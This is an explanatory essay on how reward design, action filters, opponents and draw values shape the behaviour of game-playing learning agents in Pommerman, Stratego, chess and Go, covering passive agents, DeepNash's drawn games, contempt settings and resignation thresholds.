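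Gao and colleagues' exploration experiments rule out the rival explanation. Their agents faced opponents that never moved or placed a bomb, and in the free-for-all version there was no teammate either, so waiting could never win. Yet the agents did not win once in 5,000 training rounds of 80 games each. When the researchers blocked suicidal moves, agents with the same rewards learned to win. The reward already favoured winning, but without that block the agents had no safe way to discover how.

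Passivity in Pommerman is a learning failure when judged against what a perfect maximiser would do. Cautious failed because it sat in its corner and seldom won, not because it placed no bombs. A perfect maximiser might also place none against SimpleAgent and rely on blocking instead.

### Lazy teammates and shared credit

An active teammate makes this failure harder to escape, because both members of a team receive the same final reward regardless of contribution. *Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways this can mislead training. An agent may kill one opponent, blow itself up and still be rewarded when its teammate kills the other opponent, which reinforces the self-destruction. Or one agent may kill both opponents while its teammate stays in a corner, which reinforces staying there. Researchers call the inactive teammate a lazy agent.

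Shared reward favours laziness only if the teammate can do just as well alone. If a second fighter would raise the chance of winning, an agent that maximised reward perfectly would fight. But a beginner's bombs lower the team's chances, while staying out of the way lets a capable teammate win.

One remedy is a difference reward, which RBC Borealis cites as an inspiration for Skynet. An agent's difference reward is the team's reward minus what the team would have received without that agent's actions. Suppose one agent kills both opponents, earning the team a reward of 1, while its teammate stands still. If the first agent had also stood still, the match might have been a tie worth 0, in which case its difference reward is 1. The idle teammate's difference reward is 0 because the team would have won anyway.

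Skynet used a simpler reward, giving an agent 0.5 instead of 1 if it died but its team won. This discouraged self-destruction, but RBC Borealis points out that it also discouraged useful sacrifices and gave too little credit to an agent that killed one opponent and died fighting the other.

Meisheri and colleagues removed the problem by making the teammate blow itself up at the start of every training game. Their learner then played alone against two opponents, so any reward for surviving came from its own play. But learning was still slow when they combined this with reshaped rewards and left out the easy opponents, so the active teammate did not fully explain Cautious.

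### Rewards for kills and pick-ups

In the first experiments by Resnick and colleagues, two standard learning algorithms could not play successfully against SimpleAgent without shaped rewards and very large batches of games. Gao and colleagues trained agents against motionless opponents, with shaped rewards of 0.5 for killing an opponent and 0.01 for destroying a piece of wood or picking up an item. Without protection from their own bombs, these agents still never won.

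Agents probably stop placing bombs because the early rewards are small compared with the risk. In the free-for-all version, a 0.4 chance of a loss worth −1 lowers the expected reward by 0.4, while a bomb that destroys four pieces of wood adds 0.04. The kill reward is large enough to matter, but an agent has to survive several bombs before it can collect one.

Skynet's reward table was similar. Gao and colleagues added these payments to the usual reward for winning or losing:

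| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Entering a cell not among the last 121 visited | 0.001 |
| Picking up the ability to kick bombs | 0.02 |
| Picking up an extra bomb | 0.01 |
| Picking up a stronger blast | 0.01 |
| An enemy's death | 0.5 |
| A teammate's death | −0.5 |
| Being dead on the winning team at the end | 0.5 |
| A draw | 0 |

These payments are not potential-based, so they are not guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. They also solve only part of the credit problem, because the game does not report whose bomb killed an enemy. An idle agent can therefore collect 0.5 when an opponent blows itself up.

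Navocado, the best learning agent in the 2018 competition, was trained with rewards that were introduced in stages. Peng, Pang and colleagues (2018) report in *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* that under the default reward it learned to dodge explosions and pick up items already in view. After they added a reward for pick-ups, it began to blow up walls to find more items.

They also changed the agent's choices to keep it from learning to stop placing bombs. Navocado chose any of the 121 cells as a destination, instead of a single step in some direction, and an ordinary route-finding algorithm took it there. Placing a bomb was the 122nd option. An agent choosing uniformly at random would try to place a bomb once in 122 turns on average, instead of once in six, and would have more time to get away from each one.

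Agents that had not learned to bomb wooden walls early in training never did, even when Peng and colleagues restored the original discount factor. They could still learn advanced tricks, such as kicking bombs or luring opponents into explosions. Navocado kicked its opponents' bombs more readily than its own, which let it attack without first putting itself in danger.

### Filters on suicidal moves

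Before the agent acts, Gao and colleagues' filter checks each possible move by counting the steps the agent would then need to reach a cell outside every blast. It removes the move if the bombs would explode before the agent got there. Skynet's version also forbade placing a bomb near a teammate or in a cell that another bomb already covered.

The filter lets an agent try placing bombs without being killed by its own mistakes. After training only against motionless opponents, Gao and colleagues' filtered agents won between 65% and 76% of team games against SimpleAgents. Unlike a reward, the filter need not change the agent's goal, although an overly strict rule could block a useful sacrifice or a risky attack.

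Aids can also hide how little an agent has learned. Meisheri and colleagues' imitation network won 33.1% of its games against SimpleAgents without aids and 75.6% with both. After 100,000 games of reinforcement learning, it won 34.7% and 77.8%. The aids added more than 40 percentage points, while reinforcement learning added about two. Without aids, the fully trained agent still lost 13.8% of its games against motionless opponents. Those opponents placed no bombs, so the agent's own team must have caused all of those losses.

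Kartal and colleagues tried to teach safe moves by example, using a smaller board with two players and running 24 copies of the game in parallel. A tree search chose the moves in at least one copy, and the network learned to imitate it while the other copies explored as usual. The search tried only 75 or 150 random continuations per move, but the network still learned faster than with reinforcement learning alone. The search with 75 continuations worked better, probably because it was quicker and so supplied more examples early on.

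### Easier opponents and closing walls

An agent can earn reward by doing nothing if its opponents kill themselves, so Skynet's designers kept suicidal opponents out of training. Skynet trained first against opponents that stood still, then against ones that moved at random and avoided explosions but placed no bombs. When an opponent died, the agent had therefore probably killed it.

Skynet won about 70% of its games against the motionless team but never reached 20% against the careful movers. Nearly all the remaining games were draws. Gao and colleagues partly blame those draws for the slow learning, because each gave a final reward of 0 and little indication of what to improve. Skynet won about 70% of its games against SimpleAgents but only about 10% against the scripted team that bombed only when sure of a kill.

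Meisheri and colleagues used a similar progression, and the two agents they trained with it learned significantly faster than the two they trained without it. The final version of their first agent explored furthest when its opponents could not leave their own corners. Against SimpleAgent, it often waited for the enemy to approach, which is reasonable against an enemy that reliably does so.

The rules can also stop agents from waiting forever. Resnick and colleagues planned to replay tied competition matches and, if the replay also tied, to play again with walls that close in until somebody wins. At set times, the outer passages turn into solid wall and kill anyone standing there, so an agent that never blasted its way out of its corner would eventually die.

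Closing walls do not force an agent to attack, because it can retreat to the middle and wait for the others to make mistakes. The competition used closing walls, and the scripted cautious team still came seventh. Skynet, which had trained without them, came second among the learning agents and fifth overall. These results provide little evidence about whether agents trained with closing walls would learn to use bombs.

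### Later training

*TLeague* (2020) describes a team trained from scratch by self-play. During training, a single network evaluated positions using information from both teammates, which helped them cooperate. The team beat both SimpleAgent and Navocado. Its reported win rate against SimpleAgent counts a tie as half a win, so a team that tied every game would score 50%.

Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, dealt with the fear of bombs more directly. At first, their agent was rewarded only for exploring, with 0.005 for placing a bomb and 0.1 for picking up an item. Dying cost nothing. As the agent began to kill opponents, the game's own reward gradually took over. The share given to exploration was

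α = 1 − tanh(1.2x)

where x is the average number of enemies that die per game. With no kills, α is 1. With one kill per game it is 0.17, and with two it is 0.02. When the opponents became harder and kills dropped, the exploration reward automatically increased again. A version that reduced it on a fixed schedule got stuck against opponents that dodged but placed no bombs, though Huynh and colleagues say that a better schedule might have helped.

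Their adaptive agent had to win 55% of its games against those dodging opponents before moving on, and it did. This showed that a learning agent could do better than Skynet, which had won less than 20% against similar opponents. The agent then trained by self-play and won 96.2% of its games against Skynet and 88.3% against Navocado in the final tests.

This system's game reward was −1 for a tie and −1 for dying, as it had been for Cautious, with +1 for each dead enemy. The low score for a tie evidently did not prevent good play, but it had not been enough to produce good play either. Huynh and colleagues' agent first learned to use bombs while its mistakes were not penalized.

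It still won only 5.2% of its games against HakozakiJunctions, the tree-search program that won the 2018 competition. *Real-time tree search with pessimistic scenarios* (Osogami and Takahashi, 2019) describes how that program handles the ten-step fuse. Four players with six actions each can produce 1,296 combinations per step, and a program must choose its move within a tenth of a second. An ordinary search that looks only two steps ahead never reaches the explosion. HakozakiJunctions searches alternatives for one step, then follows a single pessimistic scenario for at least ten more, in which opponents spread into several cells at once. This lets it check for an escape route before placing a bomb, without learning from the explosions.

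## Stratego: a program that let won games end in draws

The passive Pommerman agents had mostly not learned how to win. DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, won more than four-fifths of its ranked games against people, but in some games that it could have won, it moved a piece back and forth until the game ended in a draw.

### Rules against endless chasing

Each Stratego player arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board without showing the opponent which is which. The players then take turns moving one piece, usually by a single square. Moving onto an enemy piece starts a battle, which reveals both pieces and removes the lower-ranked one, or both if they are equal. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag or by leaving the opponent without a legal move. In *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) write that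 a game lasts about 1,000 turns.

A strong piece can chase a weaker one as long as the weaker one has somewhere to go, so players have added rules to stop this. The *Classic Stratego rules* on Gravon, the games website where DeepNash played, forbid moving a piece between the same two squares on five consecutive turns. The competitive rules in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) allow only three such moves in a row.

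A second rule, from the International Stratego Federation, covers longer chases. Gravon's *The more squares rule* defines a threat as a move that puts a piece next to an enemy piece, and a chase as an unbroken run of threats that the opponent evades. The chaser may not make a threat that recreates an earlier position, except by stepping straight back to the square it just left.

This rule forbids repetition, but a player can still threaten the same piece many times. The chase ends when the opponent leaves a threatened piece where it is or the chaser makes one move that threatens nothing, and the chaser can then start again from a slightly different position. Only a limit on moves without a battle reliably ends the game, and the original rules have no such limit. Strategus, now the main website for online competition, declares a draw after 200 moves without a battle.

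### DeepNash and its drawn games

DeepNash learned by self-play and chooses its moves without searching ahead. Its learning algorithm steers towards a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a zero-sum game that favours neither side, a player following an equilibrium strategy scores at least half the points on average against any opponent, counting a draw as half a win. Because Stratego's pieces are hidden, such a strategy has to be unpredictable, so DeepNash picks at random among moves that seem equally good.

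In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on Gravon. Sokota and colleagues point out that most players had left the site by then, and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. DeepNash did less well in demonstration games at the 2023 World Championship, where it won 19 and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

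DeepNash's developers noticed that it sometimes moved a piece back and forth to threaten a weaker one. The rules allowed this, but some games it could have won ended in draws. They also called the habit annoying for human opponents and noted that the Stratego federation's rules could treat it as unsporting.

Repeatedly threatening a piece can be useful. In one game that Perolat and colleagues describe, DeepNash used a low-ranked Scout to chase a Colonel, one of the strongest pieces. The human player apparently mistook the Scout for the Marshal, the highest-ranked piece, and tried to ambush it with the Spy, the only piece that can capture a Marshal by attacking it. The player lost the Spy as a result. A program that has learned to benefit from such chases may also start chases that gain nothing.

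### Two repairs

The first repair limits how often the program can repeat a threat. Like the filter on suicidal moves in Pommerman, it rules out some moves without changing the agent's goal. It may occasionally block a useful bluff, and it doesn't stop a program from wasting time by shuffling pieces elsewhere on the board.

The second repair, which the developers call eagerness, changes one of the network's inputs. The network receives a number r that measures how close the game is to a draw, from 0, when the whole allowance of moves remains, to 1, when the draw occurs. Eagerness replaces r with

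r′ = 1 − (1 − r)^α

where α = 2. Since 1 − r is the share of the allowance that remains, the formula squares that share. Halfway to a draw, the network receives 0.75 instead of 0.5. With a tenth of the allowance left, it receives 0.99 instead of 0.9.

This helps if the network can force a win but starts too late. Suppose the limit is 200 moves without a battle, a winning attack takes 50 moves to prepare, and the network has learned to begin when its input shows 15 moves left. If the input is accurate, the network begins 35 moves too late. Eagerness changes the input so that it shows 15 moves left when about 55 remain, which leaves enough time to prepare the attack.

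Changing the reward instead would have meant retraining the program, and Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices. Lowering the reward for a draw would have stopped the game from being zero-sum, and DeepNash's algorithm is meant for two-player zero-sum games. The lower reward would also have encouraged bad gambles in matches where a draw counts as half a win.

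Discounting would have kept the game zero-sum, because it shrinks both players' rewards equally. But Stratego games are so long that even a discount factor of 0.999 would reduce the value of a result 1,000 turns away to 37% of its full value.

The drawback of eagerness is that the program relies on a wrong clock, so it may attack when it should wait. Suppose patient play would win 80% of the time and otherwise draw, while an immediate attack would win 70% of the time and otherwise lose. If a draw is worth ½, patient play is worth 0.9 on average and the attack 0.7. But if the clock wrongly shows almost no time left, waiting looks like a certain draw worth 0.5, so the program attacks and lowers its expected score by 0.2.

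A losing program can also choose badly, because its clock shows only two moves left when 20 of the 200 remain. It may retreat to a square that is safe for two moves but not for 20, and lose a game it could have drawn.

Finally, any guarantee against exploitation applies only to the strategy that the network learned with the true clock. An opponent who knew about the adjustment might be able to wait for a premature attack and exploit it.

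### Reward, training or opponents?

When the program lets a won game end in a draw, it loses half of the difference in reward between a win and a loss. A perfect maximiser would not do this in a position it could certainly win, so by that test the draws were a learning failure.

The shuttling is different, because without discounting, a late win is worth as much as an early one. Even a perfect maximiser might shuttle its pieces, as long as it attacked in time. (The chess program AlphaZero likewise doesn't favour quick wins.) The reward allowed the habit that annoyed people, and because the program had learned imperfectly, some of those delays ended in draws.

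Training could plausibly leave such a habit in place. One wasted move early in the count hardly changes the chance of winning, so avoiding it earns little reward. Wasted moves matter only near the limit, when there may no longer be time to prepare an attack. Eagerness fits this explanation because it teaches the network nothing new and only makes it do sooner what it would do close to a draw.

However, an unexploitable strategy does not have to punish mistakes. If an opponent blunders into a lost position and DeepNash lets the game end in a draw, DeepNash still scores half a point, which is all that an equilibrium strategy guarantees on average. Even a perfect equilibrium player could therefore draw some won games, provided that its opponents reach those positions only by playing badly. If the aim was just to be unexploitable, those draws need not count as failures. But the developers also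 wanted DeepNash to beat people, who sometimes play badly.

Self-play may have made this worse. DeepNash practised against copies of itself, which presumably make different mistakes from people, so it may have had little practice at finishing off the positions that people get into. The evidence for this is indirect. Sokota and colleagues report that their own program draws against itself much more often than people draw against each other, and that its games against itself last much longer. But frequent draws between equal players do not show that either player failed to win a winning position.

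### Ataraxos and the shorter limit

Ataraxos was the first program to play Stratego at a superhuman level. In 2025 it beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Its training reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Niemeijer's pay followed the same scale, with a fixed fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos with a limit of 100 moves without a battle, although the limit in the match was 200. They found that this worked better than training with the 200-move limit, possibly because it discouraged "dawdling" and so produced better games to learn from. Under the shorter limit, a player that delays loses the chance to win after 100 moves instead of 200.

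The shorter limit also had an effect much like eagerness. Ataraxos's network receives the number of moves since the last battle as a fraction of the limit. In training, an input of 0.9 meant 10 moves were left, but in the match it meant 20. If the network responds to that input as it did in training, it plays as though it has half as many moves left as it really does. The table compares this with eagerness, assuming DeepNash also faces a 200-move limit.

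| Moves really left | Moves left according to DeepNash's adjusted input | Moves left according to Ataraxos's input |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 162 | 90 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | about 12 | 25 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 |

Eagerness distorts the clock slightly at first and severely near the end. Ataraxos always has twice as much time as its input shows, so it has a more useful margin for a slow attack and a less misleading clock in the last few moves.

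Ataraxos also searches before each move. It samples possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces, simulates each candidate move followed by 39 more, and estimates how good the resulting positions are. When the game is within 40 moves of the limit, this search can presumably reach the draw, whereas DeepNash had to rely on what its network had learned about the limit.

Ataraxos seems to have had no general trouble finishing games. In demonstrations at the 2025 World Championship, it played 40 games against attendees, winning 38, losing 2 and drawing none.

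Players observed that the program is more willing than people to accept a draw in the opening if advancing is more likely to lose the game than win it, as happened in the eleventh game against Niemeijer.

Ataraxos also stalls and harasses its opponent when it is behind, which some players consider rude. DeepNash lost half a point when it stalled in won games, but stalling in a losing position can gain half a point. A perfect maximiser would do the same, so better training would not remove the behaviour. The 100-move limit may even have encouraged it, because although a shorter limit presses the player who is ahead to finish the game, the player who is behind has to hold out for only half as long.

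## Chess: changing what a draw or a stalemate is worth

Strong chess programs draw most of their games against equally strong opponents, so the value of a draw should matter a lot. Researchers have tested this by changing the rules so that some draws count as wins. Programmers have also used a setting called contempt, which makes a program score a draw as less than half a win.

### Ten sets of rules, one reward

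In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns chess entirely by self-play, to test rule changes. They worked with Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007. They trained the program from scratch under the classical rules and under each of nine variants, with the same settings and a million training steps each time. The reward was always +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

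AlphaZero's neural network estimates the average reward from each position, which equals P(win) − P(loss). A tree search uses these estimates to choose a move.

Each trained program then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. To vary the games, Tomašev and colleagues had each program choose the first ten moves for each side partly at random. The draw rates below come from the charts in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*.

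| Rules | Change | Draws at 1 second | Draws at 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedo | Pawns can advance two squares from anywhere | 71.9% | 89.4% |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns can also advance two squares from the rank after their starting one | 81.0% | 96.4% |
| No-castling | Castling is forbidden | 84.4% | 96.8% |
| Stalemate=win | Forcing stalemate wins | 86.1% | 97.1% |
| Self-capture | Players can capture their own pieces | 87.8% | 98.1% |
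| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can also step sideways | 88.2% | 98.0% |
| Classical | None | 88.2% | 97.9% |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never advance two squares | 88.9% | 98.8% |
| No-castling (10) | No castling in the first ten moves | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Pawn-back | Pawns can step backwards | 91.6% | 99.0% |

Draws became more common with longer thinking time under all ten sets of rules. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that every variant may be a draw with perfect play, as most people believe classical chess is. If so, the rules affect how hard it is to reach the draw, and the decisive games come from mistakes.

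This is close to a controlled experiment, but Tomašev and colleagues trained only one program for each set of rules. Some of the smaller differences could come from chance in training, or from settings that suited some variants better than others. They also assumed the programs were about equally strong, because the new variants had no established players to test them against.

### Stalemate as a win

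A player is stalemated when it is their turn, they are not in check and they have no legal move. Modern chess counts this as a draw, although shatranj, an early form of the game, counted it as a win for the player who forced it. The modern rule can save a player who is far behind. For example, a lone king can often draw against a king and pawn because the attacker's only way to keep protecting the pawn is a move that causes stalemate.

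Making stalemate a win changes the reward for one kind of ending and leaves every other draw at 0. The game is still zero-sum, because the stalemated player gets −1.

In the fast games, counting stalemate as a win reduced draws by 2.1 percentage points. Stalemate ended 37.2% of the decisive games, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that this figure overstates the rule's effect, because AlphaZero often forced stalemate when it could have forced checkmate. Both earned +1, so training did not favor checkmate.

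About 519 of the 1,394 decisive games ended in stalemate, but there were only about 213 more decisive games than under classical rules. So more than half of the stalemates probably replaced checkmates rather than draws.

The new rule mainly helped White, who already has the advantage of moving first. White's wins rose from 772 to 1,000, while Black's fell from 409 to 394.

In the slow games, draws fell only from 979 to 971 out of 1,000. Tomašev and colleagues estimate an 87% probability that the new rule lowers the draw rate at that speed. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* (2022), the journal version of the study, reports that 31% of the decisive slow games ended in stalemate. That is only about nine games, and the figure again includes positions where checkmate was possible.

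Kramnik had expected more decisive games. He concluded that a defender can usually draw without relying on stalemate, by avoiding the endgames where it used to help. He still expected the rule to produce more wins among human players, though fewer than one might think.

In a 2020 forum thread started by jmartus, *Chess variants made with help from alpha zero article*, one commenter disagreed that the effect was small, pointing out that the share of decisive games had risen from 11.8% to 13.9% in the fast games and from 2.1% to 2.9% in the slow ones. Those are relative increases of 18% and 38%. Another commenter doubted that this was enough to persuade people to change the rules.

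Tomašev and colleagues also had each program play 1,000 fast games from each of four openings that experts consider slightly worse for one side. The effect was often larger in these games.

| Starting position | Draws, classical | Draws, stalemate=win | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied openings | 88.2% | 86.1% | −2.1 |
| Chigorin Defence | 78.2% | 78.0% | −0.2 |
| Alekhine Defence | 77.8% | 73.5% | −4.3 |
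| Dutch Defence | 74.3% | 67.0% | −7.3 |
| King's Gambit | 70.3% | 61.4% | −8.9 |

The games from each opening differed only because of small variations in computer timing, so 1,000 of them provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent games. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a rule that takes away a defensive resource matters most when a player needs to defend.

Results between people can also differ greatly from AlphaZero's. Tomašev and colleagues mention a no-castling tournament in Chennai in January 2020 in which 89% of games were decisive, compared with 3% to 16% when AlphaZero played itself under the same rule. The tournament games were fast, and the players had little experience of chess without castling.

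### Why AlphaZero did not hurry

AlphaZero also did not try to win quickly. In one game under the stalemate rule, White had a winning position and a strong rook check on move 56. The program chose a slower plan and gave checkmate on move 112, which Tomašev and colleagues comment is still a win.

AlphaZero was trained without discounting, so a slow win earned as much reward as a quick one. Winning slowly was neither a learning failure nor specification gaming, since the program still won.

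The same indifference led to some strange moves in self-capture chess. Players captured their own pieces in 52.5% of the fast games, usually sacrificing a pawn, which can open a line for an attack. About 1% of the self-captures removed the player's own queen, the most powerful piece. Most of these were unnecessary and happened in positions that were already won, since giving up a queen does not reduce the reward if the player still wins.

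Tomašev and colleagues treat the program's game lengths as upper bounds, because a player trying to win quickly would often finish sooner.

A player who delays can miss a win under the 50-move rule, which allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Tomašev and colleagues changed this rule for two of the variants, in which pawns can move backwards or sideways. Players could have used pawn moves to keep restarting the count, so those moves no longer restart it.

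Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, addresses delay without changing the reward for winning. *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021) describes an extra network output that predicts how many moves remain in the game. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the search can use this prediction to add a bonus for shorter wins and longer losses. By default, it adds the bonus only when a position's value is above 0.80 or below −0.80, and the bonus is at most 0.03.

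Unlike discounting, which affects every position, Leela's bonus does not affect close games. It is also too small to make the program accept a much lower chance of winning in order to finish sooner.

### How contempt changes a move

Contempt lowers the value that a program assigns to a draw, usually because its opponent is weaker. Suppose a program can exchange queens, which will probably lead to a draw, or keep them and play a riskier game. The table gives invented numbers for this choice, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0.

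| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Value if a draw is worth 0.5 | Value if a draw is worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange queens | 10% | 85% | 5% | 0.525 | 0.440 |
| Keep queens | 35% | 33% | 32% | 0.515 | 0.482 |

Under ordinary scoring, the program should exchange queens, but it should keep them if it values a draw at less than about 0.48.

A draw against a weak opponent still scores half a point. Valuing it at less is a crude way to correct for wrong probabilities, because a program's search normally assumes an opponent as strong as the program itself. Against a weaker player, keeping the queens might really win 45% of the time, draw 33% and lose 22%, for a value of 0.615. Exchanging them might win 12%, draw 85% and lose 3%, for a value of 0.545. With accurate probabilities, the program would keep the queens even with a draw worth 0.5.

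Against an equal opponent, the original probabilities are accurate, so contempt makes the program choose the move that scores 0.01 less on average.

### Contempt in Stockfish

Stockfish, a leading free chess program, measures a player's advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, with a draw at 0. Its contempt setting raised the scores of positions still in play but left a draw at 0, which had much the same effect as lowering the value of a draw. In December 2017, Stockfish's developers introduced a new version of the setting, initially switched off. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20171205-0625* (2017), which records the update, warns that turning the setting on would change the program's style a lot.

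A month later, the developers set the default contempt to 20 centipawns. Nicolet (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326*, explains that contempt keeps Stockfish from simplifying too soon when it is slightly behind. Against Stockfish 7, raising contempt from zero to 40 centipawns increased Stockfish's advantage from about 130 Elo points to about 160, which corresponds to an increase in average score from about 68% to about 72%.

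The developers chose a smaller value because they also wanted the program to do well against equal opponents. Settings of 10, 15 and 20 passed tests designed to detect a loss of strength against the existing version, while 25 failed. In a separate test of 20,000 games, the difference between settings of 20 and 7 was 0.45 Elo points, within the margin of error of 3.1.

The best setting also depends on who is ahead. A player who is losing should welcome a draw, even against a weak opponent. Cardanobile (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180209-1807*, describes a change that made contempt vary with the position, from −2 centipawns when Stockfish was at least two pawns behind to 38 when it was at least two pawns ahead. In a test of 16,470 longer games, the new version won 2,896 and lost 2,705, an advantage of about 4 Elo points. A second test of 19,369 games measured only 1.45 points, with a margin of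 error of 2.9.

Stockfish later replaced its handwritten evaluation with a neural network, and contempt stopped working well. Nicolet (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058*, says the developers tried hard to adapt the setting but "nothing really worked". They removed all of it except the part that varied with the position. Of the longer games used to check the change, 93% were draws, and neither version was clearly stronger.

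Five months later, Stockfish gained a related feature called optimism. The program already multiplied the network's output by a larger factor when more pieces were on the board. This favored keeping pieces when ahead and exchanging them when behind, since exchanges made a disadvantage look smaller. Nicolet (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20211121-2018*, explains that optimism shifts the point where the program switches between these strategies, so it keeps more pieces on the board even when slightly behind.

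Optimism showed no gain in fast games. In 121,656 longer games, it produced 30,762 wins and 30,287 losses, an advantage of about 1.4 Elo points. About half of these games were draws, compared with 93% in June, presumably because the developers had started testing from less balanced positions. The starting position can evidently affect the draw rate far more than a contempt setting does.

### Contempt in Leela Chess Zero

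AlphaZero gives each position a single value, which is not enough to calculate the effect of changing what a draw is worth. A value of 0 could mean a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing, and making draws worth less would change the value only in the first case. Leela Chess Zero has predicted the probabilities of a win, draw and loss separately since 2019.

In 2020, Leela Chess Zero's developers added a setting for the value of a draw. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) says the setting had little effect on the program's choice of openings.

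A likely reason is that sound openings lead to draws about equally often. Lowering the draw value by δ changes the difference in value between two moves by δ times the difference in their draw probabilities. In the queen exchange example, the draw probabilities differed by 52 percentage points, so lowering the draw value by 0.1 changed the difference in value by 0.052, enough to overcome the original difference of 0.01. If two openings lead to draws 95% and 93% of the time, the same reduction changes the difference in value by only 0.002.

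Changing the value of an outcome affects a player's choice only if some of the player's options make that outcome more likely than others do. Even then, the result may not change if the opponent can still defend. So a new value for draws or stalemates can change few results between strong, equal players but matter a lot when one side is weaker or already in trouble.

The developers also tried the most extreme draw value, in a format called Armageddon, where a draw counts as a win for Black (0 for White and 1 for Black). The game remains zero-sum, but the scoring favors Black. A version of Leela that played only Armageddon games performed poorly because White had too little chance of winning from the normal starting position. White won only 1.8% of AlphaZero's slow classical games, so if the moves had been the same, Black would have won the other 98.2% under Armageddon scoring.

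The 2023 version of contempt adjusts the program's predicted chances of a win, draw and loss instead of the value of a draw. The user enters the player's rating and the difference from the opponent's, and the search compares moves using chances adjusted for those ratings. In *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, Sadler gives the example of asking for opening ideas against an opponent rated 400 points lower. Under the standard rating formula, the stronger player should score about 91% on average, so an opening that usually leads to a draw would be a poor choice.

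Too much contempt can still make the program take unjustified risks. For preparing openings, Leela Chess Zero recommends applying half the full adjustment and warns that higher values gradually lead to "overplay". It also recommends searching at least 10,000 positions, because contempt changes only how the search evaluates the network's first suggestions, not the suggestions themselves. The announcement gives recommended settings and examples but no match results, so it does not show how many points the new method gains.

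Contempt is also useful when Leela starts without some of its pieces to give a weaker opponent a chance. If Leela assumed perfect play by its opponent, it would rate almost every move as equally hopeless. The developers suggest a contempt of 250 Elo points when Leela starts without a knight. In their tests, Leela played reasonably without a rook and a knight, but poorly without a bishop.

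## Go: when to resign, and winning by half a point

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever occupies or surrounds more of its 361 points wins. White moves second and receives compensation called komi, typically 7.5 points. The half point prevents ties, so draws are very rare and a designer hardly needs to decide what one is worth. The designer still has to decide when to stop a lost game, and whether a win by fifty points should earn more than a win by half a point.

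### Why programs resign

A program that learns by self-play generates its own training games, and a game that one side has clearly lost can continue for a hundred moves or more. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go entirely by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, spending roughly 0.4 seconds on each move. Resigning 100 moves early in every game would save 196 million seconds of searching, or about six years if the searches ran one after another.

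Like AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero receives a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and its search estimates the average reward, or value, of each position and move. Without draws, a value v corresponds to a winning chance of (1 + v)/2, so a value of −0.9 means a 5% chance of winning. The program resigns when the values of both the position and its best move are below a threshold.

A perfect maximiser would never resign while it had any chance of winning, because the reward includes no penalty for time. Resigning with a 5% chance of winning gives up 0.1 of reward on average. The designers accept that loss to save computation.

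### Estimating how often resignation is wrong

A resigned game doesn't show whether the player who resigned would have won by playing on. Silver and colleagues therefore turned resignation off in 10% of self-play games and played those to the end. The software then automatically set the resignation threshold to keep false positives (games the program could have won if it had not resigned) below 5%.

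Each version of AlphaGo Zero that generated training data played 25,000 games at a time, so about 2,500 of them ran to the end. For any threshold, the software can find the games in which a player would have resigned and count how many of those players won anyway. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Threshold | Winning chance | Games in which a player would have resigned | Games that player won | Error rate |
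|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | 10% | 2,200 | 176 | 8.0% |
| −0.90 | 5% | 2,000 | 80 | 4.0% |
| −0.95 | 2.5% | 1,800 | 27 | 1.5% |

Of these three thresholds, −0.90 ends the most games while keeping the error rate below 5%. The 4% estimate is based on 2,000 games, so it is accurate to within about one percentage point. The other 22,500 games would include about 18,000 resignations, and about 720 of those would credit the wrong player with the win.

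(Silver and colleagues do not specify whether the 5% is a share of resigned games or of all games. As a share of all 2,500 games, the middle row would be 3.2%.)

This method measures errors against the program's own play. Some of the 80 comebacks may have happened only because the opponent blundered, and a perfect opponent would have won those games whether or not the program resigned.

### What resignation removes from the training data

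Close games still run to the end, so the training data includes plenty of ordinary endgames, but it has few positions from the late stages of one-sided games. Suppose 100 one-sided games would each last 250 moves if played out. The program resigns at move 150 in 90 of them, and resignation is turned off in the other 10. The games then give 16,000 positions, and only 1,000 of those, or about 6%, come from after move 150. If all 100 games were played out, the share would be 40%.

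The network may therefore play these positions badly. This seldom matters in a match between programs, since one side is almost certain to win anyway. It matters more if a human opponent plays on, or if the players have to settle a dispute over dead stones.

Resignation can also prevent training from correcting the network's mistakes. Suppose the network estimates a player's chance of winning from an unusual position at 3%, when the true chance is 20%. With a threshold of 5%, the player resigns in the 90% of games where resignation is on, and the software records a loss. In the other 10%, the player wins a fifth of the time. The training data therefore show a win in only 2% of these games, so training lowers the estimate slightly instead of raising it to 20%. If such positions are rare, the overall error rate can stay well below 5%.

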